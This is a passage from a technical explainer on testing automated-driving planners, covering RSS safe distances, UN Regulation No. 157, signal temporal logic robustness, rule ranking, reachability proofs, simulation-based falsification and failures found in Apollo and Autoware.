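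If the other car comes over anyway, the fifth rule requires the planner to carry out an evasive manoeuvre if one exists that avoids the collision, ends in a safe situation and respects its duties to other road users. Braking at 6 m/s² after half a second avoids the collision and leaves 6.7 m between the cars once their speeds match, but RSS requires about 40 m at 20 m/s. If the planner keeps braking at the same rate, it reaches a safe situation only at about 14 m/s (50 km/h), which is very slow for a motorway. It could instead settle at 19 m/s and let the gap grow for nearly half a minute. Regulation No. 157 has a similar aim but lets the system restore its following distance at the next opportunity and requires it to avoid harsh braking.

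A car that starts at a safe distance and brakes as RSS requires whenever the distance becomes unsafe will provably never hit the car in front, as long as the car in front never reverses or brakes harder than assumed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to several lanes and conclude that there would be no collisions if everybody followed the rules and kept to the assumptions.

### Who chooses the numbers

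The proof holds for a wide range of values, but the required distance depends heavily on them. Behind another car at the same speed of 30 m/s, the values above require 79 m. If the automated car's guaranteed braking is 7 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², the distance falls to 28 m. The British Highway Code recommends a gap of at least two seconds on a fast road, which is 60 m at this speed. Changing one value can therefore take the RSS distance from more than the recommended minimum to less than half of it.

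Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. If a planner assumed that the car in front could brake infinitely hard, it would have to treat every moving car as if it stood still, and traffic could not flow. They want regulators to set the values. Some of the caution also comes from drivers not knowing one another's intentions. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for an RSS software library, explains that a car that will not accelerate could keep a shorter distance, but the library uses the shared value for acceleration because the other cars lack this information. In the cut-in, that adds about 8 m to the required distance.

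Too much caution can be hazardous. On a busy motorway, a gap of 79 m encourages other drivers to move in, and each of them creates another unsafe gap. Choosing the smallest gap that keeps traffic flowing would be no better, because the proof would then depend on an assumption that may turn out to be false in the next emergency stop.

IEEE 2846, a standard on such assumptions from the engineering body IEEE, at least partly addresses this choice. It lists the minimum set of assumptions that developers must consider (IEEE, 2022). These concern other road users' speed, direction, braking capability and response time, according to a progress report (IEEE, 2021). They cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". A developer who uses RSS for the cut-in must therefore consider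 how hard the car in front might brake. An assessor can then dispute the 8 m/s² figure, which is more productive than disputing the word "appropriate".

*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard does not settle how the ODD or the vehicle's intended behaviour should affect the assumptions. IEEE has since published a recommended practice on choosing and validating values for these assumptions, and a 2025 amendment adds lane changes and more types of road user. Researchers have also taken values from recorded traffic, as in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023), which derives limits for four scenarios. Such data show how people normally brake, but a limit derived from a recording with no emergency stops will be too low.

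Two cars can collide even if each follows its manufacturer's stated assumptions. Suppose one manufacturer assumes that cars in front never brake harder than 6 m/s² and promises that its own car will brake at 5 m/s². At 30 m/s, its car will follow another with a gap of 36 m. If the car in front comes from a second manufacturer and brakes at 8 m/s², the first car would have needed a gap of 55 m. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) points out that IEEE 2846 has no procedure for assessing conformity, does not prescribe how the automated vehicle itself must behave, and cannot guarantee that conforming vehicles are safe with one another. The paper offers a theory of which vehicles a test should admit so that they are safe together. Until regulators adopt such a theory, agreeing on shared values for these assumptions is the simpler remedy.

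### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) does not contain any view of what safe driving is. It is a language in which engineers write rules about quantities that change over time, which they call signals. A rule for the cut-in might be:

always[0, 5] (gap − 2 ≥ 0)

This means the gap must be at least 2 m for the next five seconds. The inequality is a predicate, the basic unit of the language. Engineers combine predicates using "not", "and" and "until", from which they can build "or", "implies", "eventually" and "always". The numbers in square brackets are the start and end of the period when the rule applies.

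STL can also measure how well a run satisfies a rule. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, give the usual definition of this measure, robustness, which builds it up from the parts of the rule:

- A predicate scores its own value at that moment, here the gap minus 2 m.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" the higher.
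- "Always" takes the lowest score in the interval, and "eventually" the highest.

A car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² loses 5 m of the gap before braking and 8.3 m during it. The smallest gap is 6.7 m, so the robustness is about +4.7 m. If the car reacts in 1.0 second, the smallest gap is only 1.7 m and the robustness is −0.3 m, so the car breaks the rule even though the cars never touch. A program that searches for failures can use the robustness to identify runs that came close to breaking the rule. The same formula can also run on board as a monitor.

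Engineers have written RSS in STL too, as Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2026) mention in *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic*. For a car that follows another, a simplified version could read:

always (gap < d implies eventually[0, 0.5] (braking ≥ 4 until gap ≥ d))

Whenever the gap is shorter than the safe distance d, the car must start braking at 4 m/s² or more within half a second and keep braking until the gap is safe again.

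This last rule compares a score in metres with one in metres per second squared, so the lower of the two means little unless both are first put on a common scale. The usual measure also depends only on the worst moment. A gap of 1.9 m that lasts four seconds scores −0.1 m, while a gap of 1 m that lasts a tenth of a second scores −1 m, though many people would consider the first worse. Halder and colleagues propose a measure that combines the size of a violation with its duration.

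### Why the verdicts differ

The table applies the three definitions to three runs. In each run, timing starts when the other car's tyre is 0.3 m past the marking. The neighbouring lanes are always full, so the planner can only brake, which it does at 6 m/s².

| Run | Regulation No. 157 | RSS, with the values above | "The gap is always at least 2 m" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m gap, brakes after 0.5 s | Passes | Unsafe gap, but a proper response if the car brakes until the gap is safe | Satisfied, +4.7 m |
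| 20 m gap, brakes after 1.0 s | Passes with 1.7 m to spare | Unsafe gap and a late response | Broken, −0.3 m |
| 10 m gap, brakes after 0.5 s | Collision, but the TTC of 1.0 s is below the threshold | Collision, but braking could not have prevented it and the other car is responsible | Broken, −2 m at impact |

The verdict under the UN rule depends only on the outcome, so it is the same whether the cars miss each other by 7 m or by 7 cm. The rule tests whether the planner could have avoided this collision, assuming that the other car holds its speed. RSS allows for the other car braking at 8 m/s² a moment later, so it tests whether the planner was in a position to avoid the next collision. This difference in assumptions is the main reason why the UN threshold is 11.8 m and the RSS threshold is 110 m.

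The STL rule has no condition for fault, so the third run counts as a failure even though no planner could have passed by braking. A developer can add the missing condition, for example by applying the rule only when the TTC was above the UN threshold. Without it, a long list of violations may reflect other drivers' behaviour more than the planner's.

### Turning traffic law into logic

Some laws can be translated almost directly into formulas. At up to 60 km/h, Regulation No. 157 requires a minimum time gap to the vehicle in front. For cars, this rises from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 m, at 60 km/h. An engineer can write the requirement as always (gap ≥ speed × time gap). Above 60 km/h, the regulation refers to each country's rules, so the engineer needs a separate formula for each country.

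The exception for cut-ins is harder to express as a formula. After a cut-in, the system must restore its distance "at the next available opportunity without any harsh braking". A formula needs a time limit in seconds for the "opportunity" and a braking limit in m/s² for "harsh", and the law specifies neither. It also needs an exact moment at which the cut-in begins. If one engineer allows 5 seconds and another allows 20, the same drive can be lawful under only one of their formulas.

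The general reason, according to Halder and colleagues, is that natural language is vague and ambiguous. In practice, experts write the formulas or derive them from data. The paper also mentions user studies that cast doubt on how well people can interpret rules in STL. This is a problem for traffic law, because most of the people who know what a rule means cannot read the formula. One sensible check is to have lawyers judge short traffic scenes, then compare their verdicts with the formula's results.

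Some of the vagueness may be deliberate. Legislators write "harsh" so that a court can take account of an icy road or a lorry close behind, and a fixed limit loses that flexibility. This is a good reason to be wary of putting every number into law, but a weaker reason for a developer to leave the numbers unwritten. The planner will brake at some particular rate in any case, and writing that rate down lets others examine it, which is harder if it is only in the code or the weights of a neural network.

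### Ranking rules that conflict

Formal rules soon contradict one another. In an example from Halder and colleagues, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, so the automated car cannot both stay in its lane and make progress. Engineers cannot write an exception for every such case because there are too many combinations to list.

A common alternative is to give each violation a weight and choose the plan with the lowest total, but suitable weights depend heavily on the scene. Weights that sensibly let a car cross a line to pass a broken-down vehicle might, elsewhere, let it accept a small risk of collision to save a lot of time.

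Ranking the rules avoids this. The planner first compares the possible plans on the most important rule, and goes on to the next rule only if they tie. In the example, a path that hits something ranks below any path that doesn't, however much progress it makes. Of the paths that get past safely, the best is one that later returns to its lane. The planner will choose passing over waiting behind the vehicle only if progress ranks above the rule against leaving the lane.

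Comparing plans in this way is normally slow, because a program has to solve a separate optimisation problem for each rule in turn. Halder and colleagues combine these into one problem. They round each violation to one of a limited number of levels and write the results as the digits of a single number, with the most important rule first. In decimal form, a plan with violations of 0, 3 and 7 becomes 037, and one with 0, 1 and 9 becomes 019. The better plan has the smaller number, so an ordinary optimiser can find it. Because of the rounding, two plans that differ slightly on an important rule may tie on that rule, and a less important rule then decides between them.

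The order of the rules can matter even in a simple cut-in. With a gap of only 15 m and a response time of 0.5 seconds, the planner has 10 m left to slow by 10 m/s. Avoiding a collision takes just over 5 m/s² of braking, while keeping a gap of 2 m takes 6.25 m/s². Suppose the top rule is to avoid a collision, and two lower rules require a gap of 2 m and, to protect the car behind, braking of no more than 4 m/s². If the gap rule ranks second, the planner brakes at 6.25 m/s². If the braking limit ranks second, it brakes at just over 5 m/s² and almost touches the car in front.

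No algorithm can determine the right order for the rules. The rulebooks framework lets engineers leave some rules unranked, which is more honest where people disagree, but it can produce several plans with no way to choose between them. A strict ranking always gives an answer, but the answer is sometimes unreasonable because no benefit under a lower rule can make up for even a small violation of a higher one. A safety case that relies on ranked rules should therefore justify both the rules and their order.

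### What a proof can establish

Reachability analysis covers every possible future within stated limits, while a simulation follows one at a time. Given another car's position and speed, and limits on how hard it can brake, accelerate and steer, a program calculates every place the car could be after a tenth of a second, two tenths and so on. If the planned path stays clear of all those places, no behaviour within the limits can cause a collision. Exact calculation is usually too slow, so programs use simpler shapes that slightly overestimate where the car could be, which means they may reject a safe plan but will not approve an unsafe one.

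In the cut-in, the result depends almost entirely on the limits assumed for the other car. If it can brake at 8 m/s², it can stop within 25 m, and its rear bumper would then be 45 m ahead of where the automated car's front bumper is now. The automated car, reacting after 0.5 seconds and braking equally hard, needs 71 m to stop, so no amount of computing will prove that braking is safe. If the analysis assumes that the other car never brakes harder than 3 m/s², the proof succeeds, with about 1.4 m to spare. A planner required to prove safety against hard braking at every moment would have to keep its distance from cars in the next lane that might cut in, which would again make it over-cautious.

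Theorem provers can establish a result for all speeds and distances at once. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) does this for RSS, both for cars driving in the same direction and for cars meeting head-on. It treats the two situations separately and assumes that a car must stop and change gear to get from one to the other. Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022) used the prover KeYmaera X on several designs for the decision module of a system that drives within its lane, and worked out the assumptions and invariants that the proofs need. An invariant is a condition that is true at the start and that every step of the system preserves, such as "the car can still stop in time".

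A proof's list of assumptions may be as useful as the theorem. If the proof requires the brakes to slow the car by at least 4 m/s², engineers can check that on a wet track. The theorem is about a mathematical model of the planner, so somebody still has to show that the software in the car behaves like the model, which is hard when a neural network chooses the path.

### When the measurements are wrong

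All these calculations start from a gap and two speeds that the car has to measure. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) stress that the RSS equations need both correct measurements and knowledge of the physical situation. If the car can brake at only 3 m/s² on a wet road, and the other assumptions stay the same, the safe distance for the cut-in rises from 110 m to 150 m. A planner without information that the road is wet will keep using 110 m. According to IEEE's working-group page, IEEE 2846 does not cover errors of perception and prediction.

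Developers can allow for errors of known size. The robustness of +4.7 m in the first run means that the verdict would not change if the measured gap were wrong by less than 4.7 m. In RSS, developers can add the perception delay to the response time. Adding half a second for late detection raises the safe distance for the cut-in from 110 m to 134 m.

A margin of this kind does not help if perception misses the other car altogether, because there is then no gap to measure. A program that checks these rules from the automated car's own data will also find no violation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues respond that at least two independent subsystems should be able to detect every object, which makes a complete miss very unlikely. This design is reasonable, but the argument assumes that the subsystems fail independently, and heavy rain can degrade a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

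## Searching for failures in simulation

Developers can use falsification to search thousands of simulated drives for a counterexample, a scenario in which the car violates its formal specification. The search program only changes the traffic and measures what the car does, so it can test a hand-written planner and a neural network in the same way.

### The search loop

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe falsification as an optimisation problem. The aim is to find the scenario with the lowest robustness, the number that measures by how much a run satisfies or breaks a rule. For a cut-in, the steps might be:

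1. The tester writes the specification, for example that the gap must always be at least 2 m.
2. The tester chooses what can vary and by how much, such as an initial gap of 15 to 50 m and a closing speed of 4 to 12 m/s.
3. The simulator runs one scenario from these ranges, with the planner driving the car.
4. A monitor calculates the robustness of the run.
5. If the robustness is positive, an optimiser uses the results so far to pick the next scenario, and the loop returns to step 3.
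6. The search stops at a negative value or when the budget of runs or hours is used up.

The second step largely determines what the search can find. If the tester leaves out wet roads, no optimiser will discover that the planner brakes too late on them. The tester also has to reduce behaviour over time to a short list of numbers. In an example from Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, a driver's use of the pedals over 50 seconds becomes seven throttle values and three brake values, and the program interpolates the rest.

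### A small search

The automated car in this example drives at 30 m/s, reacts to a cut-in after 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². If it closes on the other car at *v* metres per second, it uses *v*/2 metres of the gap before braking and *v*²/12 metres while braking. With the rule and the ranges above, a search might go like this:

| Run | Initial gap | Closing speed | Smallest gap | Robustness |
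|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 m | 8 m/s | 30.7 m | +28.7 m |
| 2 | 30 m | 8 m/s | 20.7 m | +18.7 m |
| 3 | 30 m | 12 m/s | 12 m | +10 m |
| 4 | 17 m | 12 m/s | Collision | −2 m |

A shorter gap lowers the robustness in the second run, and a higher closing speed lowers it in the third. The optimiser combines the two changes and finds a counterexample. The car needs 18 m to lose 12 m/s but has only 17 m, so it hits the other car at about 3.5 m/s.

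If the search continues at the same closing speed, it may try 15 m, which ends in a collision at 6 m/s, and 19 m, which avoids a collision but breaks the rule by leaving only 1 m between the cars. These bring the number of counterexamples to three, but they don't all show the same kind of defect.

Under the cut-in formula in UN Regulation No. 157, a car closing at 12 m/s must avoid a collision if the time to collision (TTC) is above 1.35 seconds. With the 17 m gap, the TTC is 1.42 seconds, so the car should have avoided the collision. With the 15 m gap, it is 1.25 seconds, so the formula did not require the car to avoid the collision. The run with the 19 m gap broke only the developer's own rule.

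Both collisions have the same robustness, −2 m, because each run ends when the cars touch. If the tester scored collisions by impact speed instead, the optimiser would select the 15 m gap and then even shorter ones, filling the results with crashes that the planner had little chance of preventing.

The two collisions can be distinguished by applying the 2 m rule only if the TTC at the cut-in is above the threshold. The robustness is then the higher of two scores, the threshold minus the TTC and the margin in the gap. The 15 m run scores +0.10 and passes, while the 17 m run scores −0.07 and fails. However, the first score is in seconds and the second is in metres. ForeSee, a tool that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues mention, handles such mixtures by scoring some parts of a rule numerically and treating the others as true or false.

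The developer might then shorten the reaction time to 0.35 seconds. The car now avoids a collision in the 17 m cut-in with 0.8 m to spare, which satisfies the UN formula but still breaks the 2 m rule.

### Deciding which collisions are defects

The UN formula is only one way to sort collisions, and researchers use several others. Applied to the same two crashes, with traffic in the neighbouring lanes, they give different answers:

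| Sorting rule | 17 m gap | 15 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 formula | Defect | Not a defect |
| Fault rule: the car drove into a vehicle ahead | Defect | Defect |
| Safe distance at the moment of the cut-in | Not a defect | Not a defect |
| Room to stop completely | Not a defect | Not a defect |

The fault rule comes from *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), which adapts it from nuPlan, a benchmark for planners. A car is at fault if it drives into something ahead, but not if it is standing still or another vehicle hits it from behind. In a side collision, it is at fault only if it was changing lanes. The rule is easy to program, but under it the planner would also be at fault for hitting a car that cut in 2 m ahead.

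*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) uses STL to discard collisions in which the other car moved in too close. Its safe distance assumes that both cars brake at 5 m/s², and allows for a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a margin of 5 m. In the example this comes to 68.6 m, so neither crash counts as a failure. The filter removes absurd attacks, but at motorway speeds it removes too much, because a planner that ignored every cut-in closer than 68 m would have no failures recorded.

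The last rule, from *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), counts a collision as avoidable if, at some moment in the two seconds before it, the car had 5 m of free space to the side or enough clear road to stop with 1.5 m to spare. Stopping with that margin from 30 m/s, at a braking rate of 6.5 m/s², takes 70.7 m, which is far more room than there is once another car has cut in. The rule does not account for the other car's motion, so it suits stationary obstacles better than cut-ins. *Teach-to-Crash* treats the result as only weak evidence of a weakness that engineers could correct.

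Comparing the planner with a reference driver gives a more balanced answer, because both face the same scenario. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated attacker to cause collisions that a careful and competent driver would have avoided. They checked the results against three models: the "fuzzy" model in Regulation No. 157, a Japanese model of a careful driver, and RSS. These classed 88.7%, 79.7% and 97.1% of the collisions as avoidable, respectively. All three classed 73.8% as avoidable and 2.2% as unavoidable, so the verdict on the remaining 24% depends on the choice of model, which a single reported percentage would hide.

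Collisions can also be unrealistic because the other vehicle moves in a way that no real one could. When Xiao and colleagues removed every scenario with physically infeasible motion, 97.2% of the avoidable collisions generated by their attacker remained, compared with only 25% for a simpler version. A collision can be physically feasible and still be useless for testing, for example if the other driver deliberately rams the car from the side. *AuthSim* (2025) was designed to reduce such attacks, and 76.6% of the collisions it generated were useful for testing.

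The simulator itself causes some counterexamples. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) found failures that appeared in only one simulator and recommends repeating at least the final ones in a second simulator. The automatic checks are also sometimes wrong. In *Bug2Scenario* (2026), people reviewed 169 failed runs from DriveFuzz, an older search tool. They found 13 whose labels differed from the tool's records and marked 19 as uncertain.

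Testers should keep the collisions they set aside and record why they did so. The 15 m crash is not a defect under the UN formula, but a car that reacts in 0.35 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² would avoid it. A developer who deletes the run loses an idea for making the car better than the legal minimum.

### Choosing the next scenario

Random sampling draws each scenario without regard to earlier results. It is easy to run on many computers at once and is the baseline that more elaborate methods should beat. In the small search, about 1.9% of the combinations of gap and closing speed break the 2 m rule, so random sampling would take about 53 runs on average to find one.

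Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the completed runs. For each untried scenario, the model predicts the robustness and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The optimiser then picks a scenario that is likely to fail or whose outcome is very uncertain. The method suits slow simulators because some extra calculation can save many runs, but it becomes difficult with dozens of variables.

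Evolutionary methods start with a population of scenarios. They keep those that came closest to a failure, swap parts between them and make small random changes. These methods can handle lists of manoeuvres for several vehicles, which Bayesian optimisation handles awkwardly. However, they need many simulation runs and tend to produce near-copies of the first failure they find.

In adaptive stress testing, an algorithm builds a scenario by choosing a disturbance at each time step, such as a swerve by another car or an error in a measured distance. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for unlikely disturbances, so it searches for the most probable failure. Engineers first used the method on an aircraft collision avoidance system. The method needs a probability for every disturbance, and if those probabilities are wrong, the failure it finds may be very unlikely on a real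 road.

*Dynasto* first trains an algorithm to cause valid collisions by driving another car in a simple two-lane simulator. An evolutionary search then replays that car's manoeuvres from different starting positions and speeds. The combination found 60–70% more valid failures than the learned driver alone, which suggests that the cars' starting positions can matter as much as their later manoeuvres.

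Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a language model as the optimiser. It takes the rule, the input names and the results of up to ten recent runs, and proposes the next run. They compared it with the tools in a 2025 competition on 21 specifications for systems such as an automatic gearbox, a line of cars following one another and an aircraft. Each competition tool had ten attempts at each specification, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt, but the language model had only 100 per attempt because of its cost.

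One rule limited a car's speed to 120 during its first 20 seconds. Random sampling never found a violation in ten attempts. The best competition tool, FReaK, which learns a simplified model of the system from earlier runs, needed 4.8 simulations on average. The language model succeeded with its first simulation every time. The solution was to keep the throttle fully open, which is obvious to anyone who knows what a throttle does, but a program that draws ten numbers at random is unlikely to produce it.

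The language model ranked first or tied for first on 14 of the 21 specifications but found no failures on four others. On one specification for a neural network controller, it found a failure in only one of ten attempts, while random sampling found one in all ten, after 38.6 simulations on average. On one of the car-following specifications, random sampling needed slightly fewer simulations than the best competition tool. No method was reliably best, so a careful tester would use at least two. None of the 21 specifications involved a complete driving system.

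### Four common tools

S-TaLiRo and Breach are toolboxes for MATLAB, a programming environment that many control engineers use. The engineer supplies a model of the system and a rule in temporal logic, and the toolbox runs simulations, calculates robustness and searches for a violation. Breach can also show how sensitive the system's behaviour is to a parameter. Ψ-TaLiRo, a newer version of S-TaLiRo, works in Python.

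Scenic is a programming language for describing probability distributions over traffic scenes. A tester can write that a car starts 15 to 50 m ahead in the next lane and then cuts in, and each run of the program produces a different concrete scene. The VerifAI toolkit can search the scenes that a Scenic program describes. It selects scenes with a random, Bayesian or other method, runs them in a simulator and checks the results against a specification. It also collects the counterexamples so that engineers can analyse them or use them to retrain a neural network.

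The choice of tool depends mostly on the system being tested. S-TaLiRo and Breach are convenient for a braking controller that already exists as a mathematical model. Scenic and VerifAI are better suited to a planner that has to deal with maps, lanes and several kinds of road user.

### Failures in Apollo and Autoware

Most published searches on complete driving software use Apollo or the open-source system Autoware, because outsiders can run both. Three studies from 2026 tested Apollo:

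| Study | What it searched for | Budget | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SafePlanner* | Collisions, cars that stay stuck, failed missions | 20,635 test cases | 520 failures with 15 causes | Random search found 4 causes in 9 hours, *SafePlanner* 10 |
| Chen and colleagues | Collisions that Apollo caused | 1,600 runs, repeated three times | 310 collisions of 11 types on average | AV-Fuzzer found 302 collisions of 5 types |
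| Cavaleri and colleagues | Varied interactions between automated cars | 24 hours | 53 collisions of 14 types | DoppelTest found 30 collisions of 4 types |

*SafePlanner* used knowledge of Apollo's code. It built scenarios systematically by combining 30 possible changes of scene, such as from lane following to a stop sign, with 32 kinds of behaviour by one other car. An evolutionary search then varied the other car's position, manoeuvre and speed. When either the systematic scenarios or the evolutionary search was replaced with something simpler, *SafePlanner* found 30% fewer causes of failure in the same time.

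At most 113 of the 520 failures were collisions. In the rest, the car got stuck or did not complete its task. In one of these, Apollo rejected a lane change because the lane centres were 3.88 m apart and its limit was 3.80 m. In a more dangerous case, Apollo detected a stationary car about 20 m ahead and had room to stop, but the part of the planner that smooths the path for comfort prevented full braking. *SafePlanner* repaired four of the 15 causes, and the resulting failures disappeared with no apparent side effects. The four did not include the braking problem or the cause of a group of 20 collisions after cut-ins.

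Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conflicts to Collisions*, tested Apollo on a straight road with two other cars. Earlier searches rewarded scenarios in which the cars came close together. Chen and colleagues first looked for scenarios with many "conflicts", in which two vehicles reach the same place within three seconds of each other, and then tried to turn the conflicts into collisions. The older tool AV-Fuzzer caused almost as many crashes, but most were repetitions, which are less useful to a developer than new types of collision.

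In *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) simulate two to five cars, each running the Apollo driving software, on a model of a street in Sunnyvale, California. To show why this can matter, they give an example in which an automated car avoids a pre-programmed vehicle but collides with another automated car that has the same start and destination, because each keeps adjusting to the other. Their method rewards scenarios that make cars change their plans in many different ways with as few vehicles as possible. The baseline, DoppelTest, rewards violations directly and tends to find the same problem repeatedly.

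The results for Autoware are more anecdotal. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware on laps among other vehicles in the Mcity test environment. Its crashes included head-on collisions. One fault occurred only when a merging vehicle was in a particular position relative to the car, so a fixed merging test could easily have missed it. Autoware's developers proposed a fix that worked. They had already listed another fault, a failure to give way, as a known limitation.

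*Txt2Sce* (2025), which turns written reports into test scenarios, found that Autoware could fail to start if it began in the opposite lane, because its overall route and local path did not match. It also sometimes failed to start in more complex scenes, where it received the destination after its control modules were already running. These faults are more a nuisance than a danger, but they show the advantage of comparing similar scenarios, because the difference between a run that works and one that fails points to the cause.

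This line of work began several years earlier with AV-Fuzzer, which applied evolutionary search to Apollo in 2020. In 2022, DriveFuzz searched for a wider range of driving errors, and LawBreaker translated Chinese traffic laws into a language based on STL and searched for ways to make Apollo break them. LawBreaker is closer to falsification in the strict sense than the three newer Apollo studies, which guide the search with scores other than STL robustness. The evidence for searching complete driving systems for failures is therefore stronger than the evidence for using STL robustness to guide that search.

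### Scenarios drafted by language models

Writing a formal description of every dangerous situation takes time and expertise. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, used language models to draft formal descriptions from ordinary ones, such as a car ahead braking hard. Their method uses STL to describe the test scenario as well as the safe response.

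Each part of the specification belongs to one road user and can change only that road user's path. A program checks the language model's draft specification and returns any errors to the model, such as letting the tested car respond before the danger is visible. A solver then takes an existing traffic scene and changes the attacker's path as little as possible until the attack works against a car that does not react. It then looks for an escape for the tested car that starts 0.6 seconds after the danger becomes visible. The specification's monitor accepts the scenario only if such an escape exists, so much of the filtering happens before anyone tests a planner.

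The checks were necessary because only 152 of the 698 attempts produced a valid scenario. The program rejected 111 of the 698 first drafts, and often only one of two drafts from the same description worked. But in the main experiment, which used specifications written by Zeng and colleagues, 203 of the 204 scenarios that the monitor accepted also passed separate checks. A language model can therefore be useful for drafting even if it is often wrong, as long as a more reliable method is used to select the drafts.

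Zeng and colleagues then tested two learned planners on 100 scenarios from city driving. The first failed in 6% of them and the second in 17%, compared with 0% and 2% in the original scenes. When they required the car ahead to brake harder, the second planner's failure rate in braking scenarios rose from 13% to 42%. The failure rate therefore depends heavily on the severity of the test and is hard to interpret unless that severity is also reported.

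Repairing a learned planner is also less straightforward than patching Apollo. Extra training on the generated scenarios reduced one planner's failure rate on critical tests from 36.8% to 34.0%. When the training examples also kept a following distance of 1.5 seconds, the rate fell to 26.7%, but the planner made slightly less progress in ordinary traffic. These planners received the positions of other road users directly, so the results do not extend to complete systems with cameras and radar.

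### Counting the same failure twice

An effective search will find the same weakness repeatedly. In the small search, every gap between 16.2 and 18 m at a closing speed of 12 m/s ends in a collision that the car must avoid under the UN formula. A program could report thousands of these collisions, but they all result from the half-second reaction time.

Researchers group duplicate failures in different ways. *SafePlanner* sorted its 520 failures into 156 groups using Apollo's internal messages, then traced these by hand to 15 causes. Chen and colleagues grouped collisions by the vehicles' paths and actions. Cavaleri and colleagues used the point of impact, the relative speed and the angle, which allow 968 combinations. Humeniuk and colleagues turned each run into a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking. For each controller they tested, a program then grouped about 200 failures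 into about 12 patterns.

The counts in the Apollo table therefore cannot be ranked. One faulty line of code can cause a bump at 10 km/h and a crash at 50 km/h, which Cavaleri and colleagues would count as two types. Two faults can also produce identical crashes. Grouping failures by cause is the most useful for repairs, but it requires manual work and access to the planner's internal data, and a neural network may have no faulty line to find.

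### Measuring what the search covered

A list of failures does not show how much of the program the search tested. One measure of this is the share of the code that the tests executed. *SafePlanner* reached 83.6% of the functions it considered in Apollo's planner and 63.2% of the decisions (points where the code can take one path or another). The measurement showed that Apollo always skipped the stage in which it should creep forward before turning right at traffic lights. The car's configured speed was above a threshold, so no scenario could have tested that code until somebody changed the settings.

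Code coverage is a poor measure of whether a planner chooses safe gaps. A planner with a minimum gap of 20 m runs the same comparison whether the approaching car is closing at 1 m/s or 10 m/s, so one harmless test covers that line of code. A neural network performs much the same calculations in every scene, so nearly any drive covers all its code.

Other measures are based on the car's behaviour. Cavaleri and colleagues draw a grid of the ways a car changed its plan, for example by slowing slightly or moving far to the left, and count the filled cells. The grid can show that a search tested many lane changes but little braking. An empty cell may mean that the search was too narrow or that the planner never makes that change, and the grid does not show which.

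Coverage of real crash types is easier to relate to safety. NHTSA divides the situations that precede crashes into 37 types. Zeng and colleagues produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of them, which together account for 46.9% of crashes. But four of the 11 types had only a single valid scenario, and testers can learn little about cut-ins in general from one example. They also need to measure variety within each type, such as how evenly they sampled the gaps and speeds.

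### When to stop, and what silence means

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed budget. Another is to stop when new kinds of failure no longer appear, but the Apollo studies show that a search can stop finding new kinds while others remain. In *SafePlanner*'s nine-hour comparison, random search found nothing new after the third hour, although it had missed most of the causes that the full method found. In one run by Chen and colleagues, three new types of collision appeared in quick succession around step 1,200, after the competing tools had levelled off.

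If 1,000 independent runs of a random search find no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that failures make up less than about 0.3% of the scenarios, weighted by how often the search draws them. This bound does not apply to traffic, because gaps and speeds in real driving are distributed differently from those in the search. The calculation also does not work for an evolutionary or Bayesian search, because the runs depend on one another.

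Even a very small failing region can be easy to reach in practice. Ten random searches for a violation of the speed rule found none in 15,000 simulations, yet any driver could break the rule by keeping a foot on the accelerator. Holding the accelerator down is one remote corner of a ten-dimensional space. Rare combinations in a planner's search space may likewise correspond to ordinary situations, such as a line of cars all braking at the same traffic light.

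A proof, unlike a search, covers scenarios that nobody ran. The braking formula for the simple car in the small search proves that no gap of 20 m or more breaks the 2 m rule at closing speeds up to 12 m/s. Nobody has a comparable formula for all of Apollo, and running more simulations doesn't produce one.

Testers can check how good their search is by putting a repaired fault back into a copy of the planner and seeing whether the search finds it within the planned budget. If the search misses that fault, its failure to find others is poor evidence that there are none. If it finds the fault every time, testers have reason to trust it for faults of that kind, but not for kinds they haven't planted.

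## From simulated failures to an estimate of risk

When a search finds a simulated cut-in at 17 m that ends in a collision, the developer still does not know whether the real car would crash too, or how often such cut-ins happen. To find out, the developer has to compare the simulator with a physical car and the tested scenarios with real traffic. An error in either comparison can make a dangerous planner look safe.

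### What makes a simulator credible

Simulation credibility means documented grounds for relying on a simulator's results for a stated purpose. The purpose matters because the same error can change the result of one test but not another. In the 17 m cut-in, the simulated car brakes at 6 m/s² and needs 18 m, so it crashes. If the real car brakes at 6.6 m/s², it avoids the collision by 9 cm. If it brakes at only 5.5 m/s², it crashes even at 19 m, where the simulated car did not. With a gap of 40 m, the car would avoid a collision at any of these braking rates.

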